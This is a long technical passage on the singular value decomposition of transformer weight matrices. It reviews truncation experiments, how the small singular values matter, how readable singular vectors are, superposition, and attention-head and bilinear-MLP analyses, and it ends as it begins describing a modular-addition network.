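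Staats and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pythia 410M, which had not been fine-tuned. In each test, they deleted one tenth of the singular values from all matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity most for every type. For the query, key and value matrices, the rise shrank as the deleted singular values got smaller. The attention output matrices depended on only a few directions. In the MLP's up-projection and down-projection, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle of the spectrum.

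### What sets the important small values apart

Those MLP matrices are also the ones whose small singular values look unusual. Staats and colleagues compared the spectra of BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law, using each matrix's own variance. In all three models, the query matrices had many singular values above the random bulk, while the attention output matrices stayed close to it. In Pythia, the up- and down-projections had singular values both above and below the bulk. In Llama, the gate and up-projection matrices had singular values below it, but the down-projection did not.

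To find out whether the outliers were learned, Staats and colleagues compared each input direction v_k with the principal directions f_j of the activations that the matrix receives, and took the largest match:

O_k = max over j of |v_k · f_j|

In one up-projection of BERT, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for singular directions at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in the bulk. Two unrelated sets of directions in BERT's 768 dimensions would typically overlap by about 0.12. During Pythia's training, the largest singular directions aligned with the activations within the first 1,000 steps, but the smallest directions of the MLP matrices did so only late in pretraining. These smallest directions are therefore unlikely to be left over from the initial weights.

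The overlap counts a match with a weak activation direction as much as a match with a strong one, so it does not measure a term's importance. As with the input-weighted error, the damage from deleting a term depends on both its singular value and the size of the activations along v_k. A term with a small singular value can therefore matter more than one with a mid-sized singular value if the activations along its v_k are large.

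The shape of MLP matrices helps explain why the effect appears in them. In a large square random matrix, the singular values reach down to zero, so many directions already produce almost no output at the start of training, and shrinking one further changes little. An MLP matrix is usually four times as long as it is wide, and in a random matrix of that shape the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest. Training can push a direction well below that level, which reduces the matrix's response to it relative to all the others. The small singular value is then a result of training, and deleting it replaces the learned response with zero.

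A matrix's shape also affects how much a truncation removes. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, the smallest tenth of the singular values holds less than 0.1% of the energy in a square random matrix and about 3% in a 4-to-1 matrix. Deleting it gives a relative error of about 3% in the square matrix and 18% in the 4-to-1 matrix. Deleting the smallest tenth therefore does more damage in an MLP matrix than in a square one, but shape cannot explain why the smallest tenth matters more than the middle tenths.

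Llama's key and value matrices fit the same explanation. They are rectangular because Llama uses grouped-query attention, and they also had low outliers that aligned with the activations in some layers. Llama's down-projection is just as rectangular but had no low outliers, so a rectangular shape allows small singular values to carry information but doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Before and after fine-tuning

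Staats and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning explains the disagreement between Hsu and Sharma. They deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix in BERT except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but deleting it afterwards lowered accuracy severely. Deleting the largest tenth was very harmful in both cases.

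Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the directions with small singular values. Hsu and colleagues truncated a model after fine-tuning and found these directions essential, while Sharma and colleagues truncated pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned and found that they could be harmful. Staats and colleagues also warn that truncating a model after alignment training, which teaches it to behave as its developers intend, could undo that training, but they did not test this on an aligned model.

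A weakness of the BERT experiment is that only the model that lost its small singular values before fine-tuning had a chance to recover. Fine-tuning could have repaired the damage as well as taught the new task, just as brief retraining rescued Sinha and Fleuret's truncated LLaMA-7B. A fairer comparison would briefly fine-tune the other model again after truncation. Measuring the pretrained model immediately after truncation, before any fine-tuning, would also help.

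The results on Pythia also count against the claim that small singular values matter only after fine-tuning, because that model was not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may still make these values more important.

The two earlier findings conflict less than they seem to. Hsu and colleagues truncated every layer and measured performance on the task the model was trained for. Sharma and colleagues searched hundreds of truncations of single matrices for the one that most improved a chosen task, and that truncation still made GPT-J worse at predicting text. Both results would be expected if the tail contains information that usually helps but sometimes interferes. Staats and colleagues suggest another reason for the LASER gains, which is that alignment can harm reasoning and truncation undoes the harm. This explanation does not fit GPT-J, which had only been pretrained.

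### Small differences between likely words

The unembedding shows most clearly why a small singular value can matter. It is the last matrix in the model, so nothing after it can compensate for an error, and one can trace the effect directly to the predicted words. Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the unembeddings of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters.

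Each row w_t of the unembedding belongs to one token t. After folding and centring, the squared singular value of a direction v_k is

σ_k² = Σ_t (w_t · v_k)²

with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. A prediction usually depends on a handful of plausible tokens. If truncation changes the score of token t by δ_t, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is, for small changes, approximately

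½ Σ_t p_t (δ_t − δ̄)²

where p_t is the token's probability and δ̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising one score by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a divergence of ε²/2. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives almost none, although both changes add the same 2ε² to the squared error in the scores. A direction can therefore have a small singular value because most of the vocabulary hardly varies along it, while the few plausible tokens differ along it a lot.

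In all ten models, Weilun Xu found that the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values held several times their proportional share of the squared difference between the vectors of the two most likely tokens. To test how these directions affect predictions, he replaced the final residual stream vector's component along them with its average over other documents, and compared the result with random changes of equal length. The replacement moved the token scores less than the random changes did, but it altered the predicted probabilities and raised the loss several times as much.

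He then truncated the unembedding. Deleting the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) more than deleting a random subspace of the same dimension. Part of this excess arises because the final vectors have unusually large components in these directions. In eight of the ten models, their squared length there was 2.8 to 5.6 times that in a random subspace, so the comparison at equal length is needed to show that the choice between likely tokens matters too.

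Removing the top 5% of directions did at least as much harm as removing the bottom 5% in nine of the ten models, so directions do not simply become more important as their singular values get smaller. Along most of the spectrum, the change in prediction was roughly in line with the change in the scores. The large exception was only in the last few groups of directions, which plain truncation always deletes first.

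The harm is also easy to miss, because the extra loss was close to zero for a typical document and the worst-affected tenth of documents accounted for most of the total. Two other studies had removed similar directions and reported that task accuracy or the ranking of the top tokens hardly changed. But when Weilun Xu repeated one of these removals on Llama 3.1 8B, the original top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length.

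Better rankings of the directions avoid most of the increase in loss. Ranking the same singular directions by their expected effect on the prediction and deleting the bottom fifth raised the loss less than random truncation did in every model. Input-weighted truncation did better still in nine of the ten models, even though it uses no information about which tokens are likely. It kept part of the four groups of directions that plain truncation deletes.

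### A tail made of sparse entries

The tail may have structure that the SVD describes poorly. A diagonal matrix with 512 equal entries has full rank and no dominant direction, but 512 numbers describe it completely. More generally, a sparse matrix, one with mostly zero entries, can have substantial singular values across the whole spectrum even though relatively few numbers describe it.

*SLTrain* (2024) trains language models with fewer parameters by writing each weight matrix as W = BA + S, where BA has low rank and S is sparse. It chooses the positions of the nonzero entries in S at random before training, keeps them fixed, and learns their values. For a 512-by-512 matrix in a LLaMA-style model with 60 million parameters, BA had rank 128 and S had nonzero values in 3% of its positions, or about 15 per row.

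| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58 million | 34.1 |
| Low-rank training, rank 128 | 43 million | 78.2 |
| Low-rank plus sparse, rank 128 | 44 million | 34.2 |
| Low-rank plus sparse, rank 96 | 41 million | 34.8 |

The rank-96 version performs better than the purely low-rank model despite having fewer parameters, so the sparse part does more than add capacity. The size of the gap is less certain because the low-rank result comes from an earlier paper and *SLTrain* tuned its own training settings.

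The singular values of the trained matrices drop sharply after the 128th. *SLTrain* measures how much the low-rank part BA and the sparse part S each contribute along the singular vectors of the whole matrix. BA accounts for most of the first 128 singular values and S for nearly all of the rest, whose distribution resembles the tail of an ordinarily trained matrix. This division is partly built in, since BA cannot supply more than 128 directions. It is more informative that the network needs the tail and that a few thousand adjustable numbers per matrix are enough to supply a useful one.

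Ordinary training does not necessarily produce a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one. Truncating the ordinary model to rank 128 raised its perplexity from 34 to 36,633, about as bad as guessing. Restoring the largest 3% of the entries in the deleted part lowered it only to 5,294. Training the values of the sparse entries while holding the rank-128 part fixed lowered perplexity to about 54 when they were in the positions of the largest deleted entries and to 52 when their positions were random. The positions hardly mattered once the values were trained, so the sparse entries found this way are not a list of connections that the original network used.

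A high-rank weight matrix can still have a short description. A researcher who finds a long tail of singular values could subtract W_k from the original matrix and check whether a few large entries hold most of the remaining energy. In the 60-million-parameter model they did not, because the remainder consisted mostly of small entries of similar size.

### Helpful and harmful weights of every size

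LASER suggests that parts of a trained matrix interfere with the model's predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, identified such parts directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They studied connections between interpretable units, such as the effect of one input token on the score of one output token. Each connection is an entry in a product of the model's matrices. The model has about 331 million connections, far more than it has parameters, because thousands of tokens and features share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

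A connection's effectiveness is how much the predictions change without it, estimated with the same probability-weighted formula that Weilun Xu used. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when it is removed, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, this connection can only make the predictions worse.

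Helpful and harmful connections occurred across the whole range of sizes. In a random sample of 7,765, about 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect. The helpful ones had a combined effect on the loss about 13 times that of the harmful ones. Effectiveness was a much better guide than size to which connections could be removed. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, though tens of millions of helpful connections remained. The most effective connections were all helpful.

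These results bear on singular values only indirectly. A singular direction combines many connections, and a small connection can lie mostly along large singular directions. In fact, Turner and colleagues attribute the interference to the narrow residual stream, which forces the connections into a low-rank matrix. Reducing the rank further can create more of it. Take three tokens, each connected only to itself with strength 1, which gives the 3-by-3 identity matrix. Deleting the direction (1, 1, 1) leaves

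```
|  2/3  −1/3  −1/3 |
| −1/3   2/3  −1/3 |
| −1/3  −1/3   2/3 |
```

This matrix is a best rank-2 approximation because the original's three singular values are equal, but it has six connections that the original lacked. Truncation can therefore add interference as well as remove it.

One could make the same measurement for singular directions by deleting each term σ_k u_k v_kᵀ separately and recording the average signed change in the loss on a sample of ordinary text. If the network does not need the tail, the changes would be near zero. If the tail is harmful, deleting it would lower the loss, as LASER found on CounterFact but not on the Pile. The sample would have to be large, since Turner and colleagues found that a single connection usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and they needed a billion tokens to measure the averages reliably. Deleting the terms in groups as well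 would reveal effects that appear only when several are missing.

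## Interpreting the singular vectors

If a matrix passes the earlier tests at rank k, the network can do its task using only the subspace spanned by the k remaining singular directions, but it may not compute with those particular directions. A subspace has infinitely many bases, and the SVD selects orthogonal directions by how strongly the matrix scales them, so they need not correspond to meaningful features. Recent studies suggest that singular vectors match features in some attention heads, but few of these studies compare the singular vectors with another basis of the same subspace.

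### Translating singular vectors into words

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black reported that singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices often correspond to recognisable themes. They multiplied singular vectors that lie in the residual stream by the unembedding matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each. In one head of GPT-2 medium's block 22, separate vectors gave lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head of the same block, the themes were unrelated to each other and included cold, rain, dogs and the undead. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) and other recent studies build on this finding.

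Millidge and Black described about 70–80% of the top 50 vectors in later blocks as highly interpretable. They judged about 40 vectors by hand from the MLP input matrix of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 blocks, and accepted a vector if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. More vectors passed in later blocks. The first vector in a matrix usually failed, the middle ones were the most interpretable, and the later ones were less so. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. This method also put the share of interpretable vectors at 70–80%, but the share did not decline over the 30 vectors. Millidge and Black called this disagreement with the hand count a major inconsistency, and warned that GPT-3 tended to assign themes to lists that had none.

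The first singular vector usually corresponded to the most common or the rarest words. Davis Brown, who had studied singular vectors in image networks, also found the first vector less interpretable than the rest. In one network it responded to a fur or hair texture that many classes share. The first vector, though the strongest, may therefore be the least informative about what a particular matrix does.

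As a baseline, Millidge and Black applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes, so not every direction in the residual stream gives a readable list. But they did not try random directions within the subspace that a trained matrix writes to. If all of a head's singular vectors give lists about writing and media, most mixtures of them probably will too. Readable lists would then be evidence about the subspace, but the individual vectors could still be arbitrary.

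Millidge and Black also tested the vectors by deleting single terms from a head's OV matrix. On a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire", deleting a vector whose list was about fire lowered that word's probability much more than deleting other vectors of the same head. Deleting a vector about ice raised it. This is better evidence than the lists because it shows that these vectors affect the model's output in the expected way. The effect was rarely large enough to change the model's overall behavior, which they attributed to many heads and MLPs contributing to the same prediction.

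The lists are also more reliable in late layers, where little computation remains between the vector and the output. Manvi and Tajreen measured this in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They took write directions from the weights, added each one to the residual stream, and compared the resulting change in token scores with the scores from applying the unembedding directly to the direction. For directions from the MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last layer. In an early layer, a list may therefore be unreadable because the unembedding translates the vector poorly, and even a readable list may not accurately describe what the vector does.

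### Vectors with nearly equal singular values

When two singular values are equal, the SVD does not determine their vectors. Together the two terms are σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Now turn both pairs through the same angle θ:

u₁′ = cos θ u₁ + sin θ u₂ and u₂′ = −sin θ u₁ + cos θ u₂

and define v₁′ and v₂′ in the same way. Multiplying out gives u₁′v₁′ᵀ + u₂′v₂′ᵀ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, so the matrix has not changed, and the new vectors are just as valid as the old ones.

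If the singular values are close but unequal, the vectors are determined, but a small change to the matrix can change them a lot. The table shows the effect of changing both off-diagonal entries of two diagonal matrices from 0 to 0.01.

| Diagonal entries | Singular values afterwards | Angle the vectors turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 and 1 | 1.016 and 0.994 | 32° |
| 2 and 1 | 2.0001 and 0.9999 | 0.6° |

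The singular values barely change in either case, but in the first matrix each new singular vector is a substantial mixture of both old ones, so its list of top tokens could change completely.

Wedin's theorem, from 1972, limits how far the vectors can turn. If E is the change to the matrix, the angle between the old and new first vectors satisfies

sin(angle) ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm of the change and δ is the gap between the first singular value of the original matrix and the second singular value of the changed one. For the two matrices in the table, the limits are 38° and 0.6°.

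A reader of the GPT-2 results raised this objection after seeing the misleading first plot of one head's singular values. The values actually fall roughly exponentially, and the first few fall faster still. In the 64-by-64 example used earlier to compare cutoffs, the singular values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6. Each is about 4% smaller than the one before, so the gap between neighbours shrinks from about 0.44 at the top of the spectrum to 0.03 at the bottom. A change with a spectral norm of 0.03 can turn the first vector by only about 4°, but it could thoroughly mix the last few. The top vectors of such a matrix are therefore fairly stable, and the weakest ones are hardly worth interpreting individually.

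The subspace spanned by the first k singular vectors can be stable even when the individual vectors are unstable. Its stability depends on the gap between the kth and (k+1)th singular values, and differences among the first k values do not matter. In a diagonal matrix with entries 1.01, 1 and 0.1, the same change of 0.01 can turn the first two vectors by 32° within their plane, but no change of that size can tilt the plane by more than about 0.7°. It then makes sense to interpret the plane as a whole. The sine and cosine of one frequency in a modular-addition network can form a pair of this kind.

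### Superposition and right angles

A large gap makes a singular vector stable without making it a feature. Take three features in a plane, w₁, w₂ and w₃, each of length one and 120° from the other two. A matrix that reads each feature and writes it back at full strength is

W = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ = 1.5 I

where I is the identity matrix. Both singular values are 1.5, so every perpendicular pair of directions is a valid set of singular vectors. At most one vector of a pair can match a feature, and nothing in the matrix makes even one of them do so.

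Cosine similarity can hide this problem. Because a plane has only two dimensions, whichever pair the software returns, one of its vectors lies within 15° of some feature, ignoring sign. Their absolute cosine similarity is therefore at least 0.966 by chance. A high similarity between singular vectors and features is hard to interpret without knowing how similar random directions would be to those features.

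The problem remains when the strengths are unequal. If the matrix passes w₁ at strength 1.2 and the others at strength 1, the singular values become 1.7 and 1.5. The first singular vector points exactly along w₁. The second has to be perpendicular to it, so one end lies 30° from w₂ and the other end lies 30° from w₃. A token list would show the words for w₂ at one end and those for w₃ at the other. Millidge and Black found vectors like this, with fire at one end and ice at the other, and suggested that the model stores opposites in opposite directions. The same pattern can arise when two separate features have to share one perpendicular direction.

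The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary. The matrix produces a positive or negative multiple of the output singular vector, depending on the sign of the input's component along v. A researcher who lists only the highest-scoring tokens sees only one of these two directions, and which one depends on the software.

Singular vectors are orthogonal, so they can misrepresent features that are not, even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. Suppose a matrix handles only two features, a = (1, 0) at strength 2 and b = (0.6, 0.8) at strength 1, which are 53° apart. The first singular vector is fairly close to a, at 15°, but the second is 51° from b and describes it poorly.

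There are also too few singular vectors for each feature to have its own, since an attention head in GPT-2 has at most 64. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These dictionaries are much larger than 64, and one published for GPT-2 small has 24,576 directions in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Singular vectors could fully describe a head's features only if the head used few features and those were close to perpendicular.

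### When attention heads align with features

Training can produce both conditions, at least in a small model. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) adds an attention head to the toy model that originally demonstrated superposition. Each token is a sum of features, and the model has to recover from the sum which features are present and how strongly. The researchers can see the features directly, so they can compare them with the singular vectors of the head's QK matrix.

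In the simplest case, 20 features shared 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend when one feature appeared in the query token and another in the key token. The features formed 10 opposite pairs in the model without the head, but when the head was present, the two features it used were perpendicular to all the others. The QK matrix had a single large singular value, with u along the query feature and v along the key feature. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 feature pairs with target strengths from 26 to 7. All 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target strengths.

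Both the features and the singular vectors moved during training. Overlapping features are harder to tell apart, so training lowers the model's error by making the features that matter to the head perpendicular. The SVD would return perpendicular vectors even if these features overlapped, but in this model the features themselves became perpendicular.

Franco and colleagues also derived where the vectors should point. Let Σ_X be the sum of xxᵀ over all the features that can appear in the query token. If the head responds to a single pair of features, and x₁ is the one in the query, then

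u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x₁

and the same formula, with the key features, gives v. If the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and u points along x₁. Otherwise it does not. For the features a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives u = (0.8, −0.6), which is 37° from a and perpendicular to b. The head needs a direction that responds to a and ignores b, and a itself would respond to both. Even when the theory holds exactly, then, a singular vector is a detector for a feature and may point somewhere else. Multiplying u by Σ_X recovers the direction of the feature, but this requires knowing the other features.

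The proof covers a narrower case than the simulations. It assumes that the target attention comes from a rank-1 matrix that already has these singular vectors, and shows that training to match the target recovers that matrix. The simulations used looser targets, so they are better evidence that a head would learn such a solution on its own.

Real features are spread unevenly. Franco and colleagues proved a limit on the misalignment when a measure of this unevenness is below one half, but the measure was between 10 and 55 for the GPT-2 dictionary, depending on the layer. They therefore fixed the features of a 10-dimensional toy model, stretched them along one random direction to make them similarly uneven, and trained only the head. The average cosine between each feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. A random direction in 10 dimensions has an average cosine of about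 0.61 with the closest of 10 perpendicular vectors, so this result is weaker than it sounds.

Two other results limit what we can infer about language models from the toy model. Each feature was present in about half of the tokens by default, and alignment held as features became rarer, but it broke down when they appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs the head had to learn then seldom occurred in training. Many features of text are probably rarer than that, although language models also train on far more data. When the head had to respond to more feature pairs than it had dimensions, the strongest pairs kept their own singular vectors, while the weakest all shared the vector with the smallest singular value, making it the least likely to have a single meaning.

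### A test on real attention heads

The features of a language model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction instead. The score for query vector r and key vector s is a sum over singular directions:

rᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K s = Σ (r · u_k) σ_k (v_k · s)

If singular vectors match features, and a pair of tokens contains only a few features that matter to the head, then a few terms should make up most of the score. Because attention depends on how keys compare with each other, they applied the formula to the difference between one key and the average of the others.

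The experiments used attention heads that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads that Mary and John went out and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". In Pythia-160M, the score differences were spread over many singular directions early in training and became concentrated later. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the full difference, although in some heads the differences did not become strongly concentrated. Most GPT-2 heads needed similarly few directions over 128 prompts.

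The count of one to four is probably too low. Franco and colleagues counted the fewest terms whose sum reaches the total, but terms can be negative. If the contributions are 6, 5, −5 and −4, the total is 2, and the first term alone exceeds it even though all four are large. Their other measure, which compares the terms' sizes and ignores their signs, avoids this problem and also showed growing concentration.

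That measure stopped improving with training when they randomly rotated the u's and v's but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values cannot explain the result. However, these rotations change the QK matrix itself, so the control shows only that the trained matrix suits the model's activations better than a random matrix with the same spectrum would. It does not compare the SVD with other ways of splitting up the trained matrix.

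The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. In those heads, truncating to the k largest singular values before interpreting the directions could remove the ones that the head used for the task.

### Learning which directions a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues chose directions by their effect on the model's predictions. In GPT-2 small, they gave every singular direction of every attention and MLP matrix a mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while a penalty pushed as many masks as possible towards zero. (Like *From Weights to Concepts*, they write inputs as rows, so their u's read and their v's write, the reverse of the convention used here.)

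| Task | Directions masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70%, 79% | 77% |
| Complete a later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 33% |
| "He" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75%, 77% | 86% |

The model used more than the 3% to 9% of directions left unmasked. Except in the QK matrices, a masked direction stayed active but received activations from an altered prompt, such as one with different names. The masks therefore identify the directions that carry the difference between the two prompts. Directions that do the same thing for both prompts, including many that the model needs to produce grammatical text, can be masked without hurting performance.

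Some of the retained directions had clear roles. In the QK matrix of a head that copies names, the first singular direction picked out the opening token of any prompt. Another direction gave names an average score of +3.5 and verbs an average of −4.4, and another responded strongly to people's names.

The pronoun task shows why a readable token list is not enough to tell what a direction contributes. The top direction of one OV matrix in the last layer had a singular value of 22.1, and its list began with "herself" and "her", but training drove its mask almost to zero. Its average activation was 0.755 when the correct answer was "he" and 0.774 when it was "she", so it pushed towards feminine words by nearly the same amount in both cases. A direction in the layer below had a similar list and a singular value of only 9.2, but its average activation was −0.27 for "he" and 0.65 for "she". Multiplying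 the difference between the two activations by the singular value gives 0.4 for the first direction and 8.5 for the second.

Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the activations of the pronoun directions with their averages from prompts of the opposite gender, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. In some runs they also multiplied the singular values:

| Multiplier | "He" answers that became "she" | "She" answers that became "he" |
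|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The first row is the most informative. At their natural strength, these directions can account for most "he" answers but few "she" answers, so something else in the model must support "she". The perfect scores at higher multipliers are almost guaranteed, because a direction that raises "he" relative to "she" will eventually decide the answer if enough of it is fed directly into the final layer.

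Ahmad and colleagues also state that their learned selection reproduced the model much better than the largest directions or random ones did, but they give no figures. More importantly, they do not compare it with a selection from a rotated basis. Masks can only choose among the directions they are given, and a small set of rotated directions might have reproduced the model equally well.

### MLP matrices

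*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) pairs each MLP direction that detects an input pattern with the direction it writes, and measures how much each pair contributes to a prediction. In GPT-2 models, this was orders of magnitude faster than training a sparse autoencoder or a similar surrogate model. Xue and Andrzejak also argue that the method is more faithful because its terms come from the weights. The speed is an advantage, but any exact decomposition is faithful to the weights in this sense, because its terms add up to the same matrix.

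A further difficulty is that the nonlinearity inside an MLP acts on each neuron separately, while a singular direction of the input matrix usually spreads over many neurons. Suppose two singular terms send (1, 1) and (1, −1) to a pair of neurons that replace negative numbers with zero. Their sum is (2, 0), which the neurons leave unchanged. Separately, the two terms produce outputs of (1, 1) and (1, 0), which add up to (2, 1). The effect of one term depends on which others are active, so it cannot be determined from that term alone.

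Individual neurons do not have this problem, and they may be better units than researchers once thought. Millidge and Black dismissed them because most seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. A study of an MLP's singular vectors should therefore also compare them with the MLP's neurons.

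Manvi and Tajreen compared the SVD with another method, which splits a matrix into blocks of columns and takes the top two singular vectors of each block. They measured the average share of the layer's real output energy along each write direction, minus the share along a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, this difference averaged 10.7% for the block vectors and 1.6% for the same number of singular vectors from the whole matrix. They conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly.

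The averages do not support that conclusion. At the default block size there are 36 vectors of each kind. The whole-matrix vectors are perpendicular, so their shares cannot add up to more than 100%, and their average cannot exceed 2.8%. Their actual average was 1.6%, so together they captured about 58% of the output energy. The shares of the block vectors add up to 385%, which is possible only if many of them point in nearly the same direction, so that their shares include much of the same energy. A fair comparison would measure how much energy each set captures jointly.

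### Bilinear MLPs

One way around the nonlinearity is to change the architecture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied MLPs that multiply two linear maps of the input together, neuron by neuron, and apply no other nonlinearity. Such layers perform only slightly worse than the gated MLPs in current models. The output along any chosen direction is then xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Its eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i split the output exactly:

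xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)²

Because Q is symmetric, its eigenvectors are also singular vectors, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Each output feature has its own Q, so eigenvectors for different features don't have to be perpendicular, and their total number can far exceed the input dimension. This removes two of the main objections to using one SVD for a whole matrix.

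Pearce and colleagues took output features from sparse autoencoders in three small language models and tried to predict each feature's activation from its top eigenvectors. On inputs where the feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two gave more than 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 means the prediction accounts for a little over half of the variance, so two eigenvectors explain much of a feature's activation but not all of it. The result also depends on the autoencoders, since training them for longer greatly improved the approximation.

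Their most detailed example, which they describe as cherry-picked, is a feature that activates after a word such as "not" and makes positive words more likely. It activates only when there is both a negation and something that would otherwise lead to a negative word. Its Q had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. The activation predicted from the two corresponding eigenvectors had a 0.66 correlation with the real activation, rising to 0.76 for large activations.

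A simpler calculation explains the pair of opposite eigenvalues. If p measures negation and q measures negative sentiment, a layer that needs both can compute their product,

pq = ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)²

so one eigenvector is the sum of the two features and the other is their difference. Neither is a feature. The rank is exactly 2 and the computation is easy to understand, but a researcher who tried to name the eigenvectors one at a time would have to name two mixtures. The plane they span is again the better unit, and finding the features within it takes information that the eigenvectors do not contain.

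Pearce and colleagues similarly expect that, at higher ranks, requiring eigenvectors to be orthogonal will make them harder to interpret. Their method also needs meaningful output directions to begin with, and it does not apply directly to the gated MLPs in most current models because these contain a nonlinearity.

### Separating real units from artefacts

Random rotations test whether the SVD's choice of basis matters. Let U_k and V_k hold the k output and input directions as columns, let S hold the square roots of the k singular values on its diagonal, and let R be a random k-by-k rotation. Then

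W_k = (U_k S R)(V_k S R)ᵀ

for every R. Each column of the first factor, paired with the matching column of the second, is an alternative term, and the k terms add up to exactly the same truncated matrix. The researcher mixes terms from many such rotations with the original ones and has people or a language model label them all without knowing which is which. If the rotated terms are just as readable, the labels describe the subspace. The same comparison works for learned masks and for the concentration of attention scores, and it would fill the main gap in the studies of GPT-2 and Pythia.

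Checking stability within one network takes little compute. The researcher recomputes the SVD at a nearby checkpoint, or after adding a little noise, and measures how far each vector has rotated. If several vectors rotate a lot but the subspace they span barely changes, the researcher should interpret them as a single group.

Comparing networks trained from different random starting points is harder because the coordinates of their residual streams are unrelated. Cosines between their vectors are meaningless until the vectors are in a shared space, such as scores over the vocabulary or the pixels of an image. For bilinear networks trained on handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 between the top eigenvectors of different runs. *SVCCA* (2017) compares whole subspaces by running two networks on the same inputs and finding the directions in each whose activations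 are most strongly correlated. A subspace may recur in every run even if its singular vectors do not. However, recurrence alone does not prove that a vector or subspace is a meaningful unit. A vector whose highest-scoring words are the most common ones would probably appear in every language model, because word frequencies are the same for all of them.

A causal test is most informative when the researcher changes a direction's activation by a naturally occurring amount, for example by replacing it with its value on a contrasting prompt, and makes the change inside the layer so that later layers can respond. The researcher should predict the effect beforehand and compare it with the effect of rotated directions that change the layer's output by the same amount.

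The inputs should also include features that the proposed unit is supposed to ignore. In the example with three features and unequal strengths, deleting the second singular direction makes the matrix give the same output for w₂ and w₃. A researcher who had labelled that direction "w₂" and tested only inputs containing w₂ would see the expected damage and take it as confirmation. If they also tested inputs containing w₃, they would find equal damage and could see that the label was wrong.

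## The whole procedure on one matrix from a modular-addition network

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. The explanation also accounts for the rank of one of the network's matrices, which is almost exactly 10. The network has one layer, four attention heads, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons, with no layer normalisation. It reads two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 steps, and it grokked after about 10,000.

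### The matrix

The MLP output matrix W_out turns the 512 neuron activations into a vector in the residual stream. The unembedding W_U turns that vector into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. Because there is no nonlinearity between the two matrices, Nanda and colleagues studied their product,

W_L = W_U W_out

which has 113 rows and 512 columns. As in an attention head, a change of coordinates between the two factors can alter their singular values but not their product.

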